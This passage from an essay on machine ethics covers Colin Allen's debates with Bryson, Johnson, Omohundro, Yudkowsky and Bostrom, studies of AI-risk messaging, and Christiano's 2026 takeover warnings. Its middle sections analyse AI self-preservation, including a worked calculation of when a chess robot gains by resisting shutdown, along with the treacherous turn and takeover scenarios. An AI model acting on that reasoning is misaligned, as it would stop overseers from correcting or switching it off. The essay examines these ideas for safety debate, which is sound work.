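The computer scientist Joanna Bryson objected in the 2011 discussion that Allen had left out moral philosophy. She thought he should ask whether our moral code ought to treat machines as agents, or as beings we owe something to. She answered that it is unethical to build machines to which we have obligations, and that some human must always be legally and morally responsible for what a robot does. A British research council had published similar principles.

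Allen replied that questions about obligations to machines were the kind of science fiction he wanted to avoid. He was confident that no machine built in the next five to ten years would give us reason to hesitate before turning it off. He found the council's principles too bland or too friendly to the establishment. He thought one of them, that robots are products and should be safe, was equally true of toasters.

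This answers Bryson's point about obligations better than her point about responsibility, which concerns machines already in use. In the book, Allen and Wallach admit that people might call a machine a moral agent to shift blame onto it, but they reply that someone who hires a contract killer is still guilty of murder. That seems legally right, but they had also predicted that companies would try to use the machine's status to limit their liability, so Bryson had good reason to want a firm rule.

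In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Danielson raises a more fundamental objection to the book's stress on autonomy. He argues that its word "(ro)bots", which covers both robots and software, makes some problems look more urgent than they are. Unlike the control software in the 2003 blackout, a program that collects personal data from the web does not have to act within moments, so its owner cannot use cost as an excuse for avoiding human oversight.

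Allen gave a partial answer to a similar point from the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who wanted to keep humans in the loop. Allen said that companies already ran systems with almost no moral safeguards and no one watching, and he doubted that they would pay for supervisors once the machines got better. That forecast is plausible, but it does not show that companies should be allowed to run systems unsupervised. For data collection and much else, a law requiring supervision might help more than a morally sensitive program.

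Allen took Deborah Johnson's criticism more seriously than the others. Johnson, who works on computer ethics, asked why he and Wallach focused on autonomy when people and machines work together in larger systems and people often set the machines' roles. In the 2022 Carnegie Council conversation, Allen says that their book had not really dealt with this, though he does not go as far as Johnson and still thinks building better machines is a big part of the job. But he had noticed that the machines stayed fundamentally dumb while people did all the adapting, and that this itself created ethical problems.

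This led to his work with Brett Karlan on practical wisdom. They say it consists mainly of broad knowledge and skill, together with an awareness of one's own limits and those of the situation. They want ordinary users to be able to acquire it through training. The Uber crash in Tempe illustrates their point. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the self-driving car made a mistake, but it had been driving well, so she was mostly looking at her phone. She noticed the pedestrian too late. A better neural network might have prevented the pedestrian's death, and so might a job that did not require someone to stay alert for hours while nothing happened.

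Allen suggests training owners of self-driving cars in simulators that show them where the software fails, as airlines do with pilots. He also thinks designers should occasionally surprise users so that users realize they don't fully understand the system. He doubts car companies want this, because it would remind customers of the risks.

He and Karlan were much harsher about Delphi, the program trained on human moral judgments. In Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, they report that it rated $15 as a reasonable amount to spend on Christmas presents for one's children, $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. Allen even got it to return a verdict against releasing a system like itself. Its verdicts were statistical blends of opinions that paid online workers had given about similarly worded situations.

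Delphi slightly complicates Allen's case for putting existing systems first. Its developers worked on the morality of near-term machines, as Allen had long urged, but he thought they did it badly. He and Karlan fault them for ignoring two decades of work on machine morality and for assuming that the cure for bad technology is more technology. So more attention to near-term systems may not help much unless the people working on them know what others have already tried.

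### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 people each from the United States and Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated the different risks.

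The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read them also rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harms. The main exception was in the second experiment, where these readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses, and there was no such drop in the larger third experiment. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

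*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". This goes too far, because Hoes and Gilardi measured what members of the public thought just after reading a few headlines. They did not measure funding or research effort, which is the subject of Allen's cloning story. Researchers have limited time, so work on one problem can take time from another even if they worry about both. The study is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make the public forget about present harms, but it provides little evidence about laboratories or legislatures.

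Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues want to mobilize the public. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), they tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that messages about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health raise concern about AI, while warnings of extinction have not produced lasting mobilization. If they are right, the imbalance Allen saw among writers in 2009 does not exist among ordinary people.

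One case suggests that near-term and long-term work need not compete for funding, though a single grant doesn't show how most of the money is divided. The Future of Life Institute, best known for its warnings about existential risk, recommended $180,000 for a Wallach project on driverless cars, service robots, drones and autonomous weapons, according to Kumar's *AI Researcher Wendell Wallach* (2016). The project brought together people from machine ethics and people trying to align future superintelligent machines with human values. The Hastings Center's *Control and Responsible Innovation* treats the two fields as at least potentially complementary.

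### Near and far in 2026

Consumer AI agents now send email and make purchases for their users, as Fortune reported in December 2026. Twenty years after a computer refused Allen's credit card, one program can decide to buy something and another can decide whether to allow the purchase. If the agent buys the wrong thing, that immediately raises the old question of who is responsible.

Criminals use AI too, and CyberScoop reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted cyberattacks were rising. This fits Allen's argument because the harm is happening now, and people can work to prevent it without knowing when superintelligence will arrive.

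Personal agents are harder to separate from concerns about superintelligence. Whether an agent does what its owner wants when unsupervised is a practical problem for anyone who gives it a credit card. It is also an early version of what worries people about superintelligence, so research on it could serve both concerns. Allen's ten-year window, which ended in 2021 when counted from 2011, now runs to 2036, and some forecasts put human-level AI well before that. Someone who followed his rule today would have to spend some time on machines that he could reasonably leave to science fiction in 2011.

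The problems of existing AI systems and those of superintelligence still only partly overlap. If a hospital's software wrongly refuses treatment, someone needs to fix it whatever happens with superintelligence. Fixing it would not show how to supervise a machine much cleverer than its supervisors.

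## How Allen's view differs from Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom

Yudkowsky, Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom think that a machine much cleverer than its makers could be catastrophic, and that people should work on the danger well before anyone can build one. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. Machines may one day be far more intelligent than people.
2. A highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal.
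3. Almost any goal gives the machine a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off.
4. If people give such a machine the wrong goal, they may never get a second chance.
5. So they should start on the problem early.

The first step goes back to I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, quotes that argument. Bostrom named the second step the orthogonality thesis. The third comes mainly from Omohundro, and Bostrom later developed it under the name "instrumental convergence". Yudkowsky did the most to argue for the last two.

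Yudkowsky put the argument to the economist Bryan Caplan as a list of statements and asked which ones Caplan denied. His example was a machine that makes paperclips, which could hurt people without hating them because they are made of atoms it could use for paperclips. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found some of the other wording too full of jargon to judge.

### Omohundro's chess robot

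Omohundro (2012), in *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good*, imagines a robot whose only goal is to win many chess games against good opponents. If someone unplugs it, it will win no more games, so it has a reason to stop them, even though nobody has programmed it to protect itself. It also has a reason to resist anyone who tries to make it play checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. It may break into other computers to get more computing power and improve its game, and rob people at cash machines to pay for chess books and tutoring.

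Omohundro assumes that the robot is rational in the economist's sense. It has a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, and it chooses the action with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome. He calls the subgoals that follow from this kind of rationality "drives" and sorts them into self-protection, acquisition, efficiency and creativity. A machine can ignore a drive, but it will then pursue its goal less effectively.

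Omohundro doubts that programmers can forbid bad behavior one piece at a time. If they penalize a robot for coming within ten feet of a cash machine, it can rob people just outside that distance. If they forbid it to use force, it can hire someone else to do so. He proposes that engineers first build deliberately limited systems, with mathematical proofs that they will stay within their limits, and then use them to help design more powerful ones.

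Allen and Wallach's reply, "Natural Born Cooperators", is mostly about the first step of the argument. They say nobody knows the computing power of the human brain, or even of *C. elegans*, a roundworm (they call it a flatworm) with only 302 neurons but a wide variety of receptors. They add that IBM's Watson and a tractor can both do many things that no squirrel can.

They say Omohundro's account of the drives revives *Homo economicus*, the selfish utility maximizer of twentieth-century economics. Cooperation, however, is common in nature, even among bacteria. They also accuse him of what Yudkowsky, in the same volume, calls the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, which is to assume that a superintelligence would make a cheesecake the size of a city because it could, without any reason to think it would want to.

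The cheesecake charge seems wrong, since Omohundro does give the robot a motive to resist, which is to win more chess. Cooperation among bacteria also tells us little about a machine that engineers build to maximize a score. But Omohundro partly invites the comparison by claiming that natural selection makes animals more and more rational. Allen and Wallach reasonably ask how anyone could test whether today's squirrels are more rational than their ancestors.

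They make a better objection in passing, which is that such behavior is far from certain to maximize the robot's expected utility. Whether they are right depends on the owner's plans and the robot's chance of resisting successfully. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot expects to win 10,000 more games if it keeps running. Its owner wants to turn it off for one night, which would mean 10 fewer wins, but will scrap it if it resists and fails. If it complies, it can expect 9,990 wins. If it resists, it can expect 10,000 wins multiplied by its chance of success, so it should comply unless that chance is above 99.9 percent. If the owner plans to scrap it anyway, it can expect no more wins by complying, so it should resist however poor its chances are.

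A machine with a selfish goal may cooperate for a long time if people are stronger than it is and treat it predictably. Omohundro similarly expects agents to seek peace when they cannot overpower each other. Allen and Wallach call this view Nietzschean, but they don't show that it is false. A superintelligence might well have better than a 99.9 percent chance.

### Yudkowsky and the limits of testing

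Yudkowsky's chapter *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes two ways a well-meaning programmer could fail. One is a philosophical failure, in which the programmer builds the wrong thing. Yudkowsky's example is an AI programmed to bring about communism because its makers believe communism will make people happy. They have fixed the means, so the AI cannot change course if people turn out to be miserable.

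In a technical failure, the code does not do what the programmer thinks it does. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed training simple machines to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then using what they had learned as the emotional values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky asks whether a superintelligence built this way might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it passes every test. The fault appears once it is powerful enough to get its smiles some other way, and by then its programmers may be unable to change it. (Hibbard replied that the criticism did not apply to this kind of learning in general, and he had already revised the proposal so that human agreement would correct the machine's idea of happiness.)

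In "Friendly Advice?", his sole-authored reply to Yudkowsky's chapter, Allen compares Yudkowsky's warnings to a stockbroker's advice to "buy low, sell high", because they are impossible to fault but of no practical use. He is tired of the story about an army neural network that was supposed to spot tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Allen had first heard it more than 25 years earlier, and Yudkowsky admits in a footnote that it may be apocryphal. Allen also complains that Yudkowsky cites nothing later than 2004 and asks readers to "flash forward" to a superhuman AI without giving any clue about how it came to exist.

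Allen thinks the route to superhuman AI matters because engineers work by repeatedly testing and refining the designs they inherit. A superhuman AI that developed out of self-driving cars might be dangerous in different ways from one that developed out of military robots. The risks might also differ between a machine that reasons from explicit principles and one that has learned its behavior from examples.

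This point has held up well, although neither man foresaw how developers would build AI. Backpropagation trains a layered neural network by adjusting its connections to reduce its errors. Yudkowsky compared early faith in networks trained this way to alchemy, and Allen remarked that advice not to rely on backpropagation was hardly new. Today's language models are layered networks trained by backpropagation. Yudkowsky's own suggestion, an AI that proves each change to its code safe before making it, does not suit them well, because nobody can yet determine their goals by reading their code.

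But Allen doesn't answer the problem of the smiling faces. He relies on testing and refinement, and Yudkowsky argues that tests on a weak machine may not show what a powerful one will do.

### Friendly AI in *Moral Machines*

Wallach told his audience that the last chapter of *Moral Machines* opens with the singularity and the difficulty of ensuring that very intelligent machines will be friendly. Later, he and Allen predict that legislatures will face demands to restrict or even ban sophisticated AI long before they consider giving robots rights, and that officials will find it hard to tell real social problems from speculative ones.

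In *Book review* (Bayesian Investor, 2009), Peter McCluskey calls Allen and Wallach's book "complacent" about superhuman AI. He says it mentions an argument that any AI would value humans because the diversity of their ideas would help it search for new ones. McCluskey asks what would stop the AI from altering people's minds to make them more diverse. He also says that Allen and Wallach wonder whether advocates of friendly AI are trying to calm fears about AI, but in his experience those advocates had been trying to frighten AI researchers.

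Allen and Wallach later answered the charge that they had slighted friendly AI in a chapter for the collection *Robot Ethics*, excerpted in the LessWrong post *Allen and Wallach on Friendly AI*. They grant that Yudkowsky's work on stable goals would be valuable for artificial moral agents if it succeeded, but they doubt that it will succeed soon. They also say that discussing how to apply sophisticated machine learning to morality is speculative until someone develops it. They nonetheless encourage the two communities to collaborate. Their reply addresses whether friendly AI research is practical, but it doesn't answer McCluskey's complaint about the danger itself.

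### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, argue that moral theories good enough for ordinary machines could be disastrous in a very powerful one. They imagine an unstoppable genie that will return in fifty years and ask you for a set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe forever. Like the golem of Jewish folklore, it follows instructions exactly, with no common sense. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone states to it.

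If you tell the genie to maximize pleasure, it may fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating its most pleasant experience. If you tell it to minimize human suffering, it may painlessly kill everyone. If you tell it to satisfy as many human desires as possible, it may rewire people to want only to lie quietly on the ground. Separate rules against harm are no safer, because the genie will look for ways around them.

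The card software from Allen's story shows how a harmless instruction can become dangerous when given to a more capable system. Suppose a company tells its software to minimize complaints from honest customers whose cards it has refused. Ordinary software can only do this by approving more of the doubtful payments, as the company intended. A far more capable system might block the complaints line or frighten customers into silence if that were easier.

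Muehlhauser and Helm do not trust learning from examples either, and they cite the story of the tanks as support. In 1982, Good had suggested a machine that would study many examples of behavior that people call ethical and work out a general theory from them. This is quite close to what Allen calls bottom-up design.

They prefer to give the machine the values people would have if they knew more and had thought longer. They admit that they don't know whose values to use, how much those values would agree, or whether any computer could work them out. So Allen could make the same complaint about them that he made about Yudkowsky.

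The literal-minded genie is also an outdated picture of AI, because current language models usually understand what people mean by a loosely worded request. Yudkowsky would answer that a machine can understand what its makers meant without having that as its goal. Language models therefore make a disaster caused by simple misunderstanding less likely, but they don't show whether a machine will aim for what its makers intended.

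### Allen and Bostrom

Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, two years after Allen's commentaries, so any comparison has to be reconstructed from what Allen wrote about other people.

Allen and Bostrom disagree less about whether and when machines will reach human-level ability than their reputations suggest. In the 2010 interview, Allen calls it an open question whether there are any limits to what machines can do. He doubts predictions of a rapid take-off within 25 to 30 years, but would be "very surprised" if his grandchildren or great-grandchildren did not live among robots that could do anything a person can do. Bostrom thought that the AI experts surveyed for his book gave too little weight to late arrival dates for human-level AI. He takes more seriously than Allen the possibility that machines will go from human level to far beyond it very quickly.

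Allen would probably accept most of the orthogonality thesis too. His chart puts autonomy and moral sensitivity on separate axes, so a machine can act alone for a long time without registering the harm it does. He also said in 2010 that the conflict between selfish inclination and duty may belong to a kind of psychology that artificial agents lack. He could more easily dispute the thesis for very high intelligence. If general intelligence requires good judgment about particular cases, as he suggests, then a superintelligence might understand morality very well. Bostrom could accept this and reply that the machine might still not act on that understanding.

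Allen and Wallach openly dispute the third step, but their examples of cooperation are weaker evidence against Bostrom than against Omohundro. Bostrom claims only that certain subgoals would be useful for a wide range of final goals. He also describes a "treacherous turn", in which a machine cooperates while it is weak because that serves its goal, and stops once it is strong. The chess robot that lets its owner turn it off for the night is a simple case, and its good behavior is no evidence that it would behave well with more power.

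Allen has no direct answer to the fourth step, which is the biggest gap in his case. Operational and functional morality both improve by correction, as when a company finds that its software has stranded customers and changes it. Anyone who believes such correction will always be possible needs to explain why a much more intelligent machine would allow it, or why nobody will build a machine that could prevent it.

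### What early work is worth

The case for starting early often rests on expected value. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which far outweighs a harm such as a refused credit card.

But the value of work done now depends on how much it lowers the risk. Suppose a research program could cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.99 percent, which would save 800,000 lives in expectation. If Allen is right that researchers know too little about how anyone will build such a machine, and the program therefore has only one chance in a thousand of being relevant, it would save 800 lives in expectation.

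The same researchers might instead work on the law of self-driving cars. In Norvig's example, putting those cars on half of America's highways saves 11,000 lives a year. If the researchers had an even chance of making this happen a year sooner, their work would save an expected 5,500 lives. With these invented numbers, the long-term program is the better choice if its chance of being relevant is more than about 1 in 145.

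Allen's doubts about method therefore matter a great deal here, and more than his doubts about timing, because a later catastrophe would kill just as many people. A distant date does make today's research more likely to become useless as technology changes, and it gives later researchers time to do better work. But someone who is 99 percent sure that Allen is right about the singularity can still be left with the original 80 million expected deaths.

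Bostrom would also count the future generations who would never live, which makes the total so large that even a one-in-a-billion chance of the research being useful could outweigh the cars. Some people think this shows how important the research is, while others think it shows that the calculation is wrong. Good was already worried about neglect in 1982, when he wrote "The urgent drives out the important", a line quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*.

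Allen's doubts about method were reasonable in 2012, when nobody could experiment on anything like the machines in question, but they are weaker now. The sophisticated machine learning that he and Wallach were waiting for exists, and researchers can test whether a model exploits loopholes in its instructions or resists correction. Their findings may not apply to a superintelligence, but the chance that they will is surely better than it was in 2012.

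### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, warned in Toronto in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*; also reported in Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that nobody, including the American president, can stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

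*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gives Paul Christiano's estimate for the coming year alone. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that he sees a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. If both estimates cover roughly the same period, they imply that such a machine would have about a 30 percent chance of taking over. These are one expert's estimates, and nobody has a track record of predicting events like this. His 10 percent also can't simply replace the 1 percent in the earlier sum, because a takeover might not kill everyone.

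Allen doubts that a singularity is near largely because of what machines cannot yet do, which is reassuring only while those limits last. Christiano thinks machines could overcome them within a few years. According to Patel, Christiano also thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.
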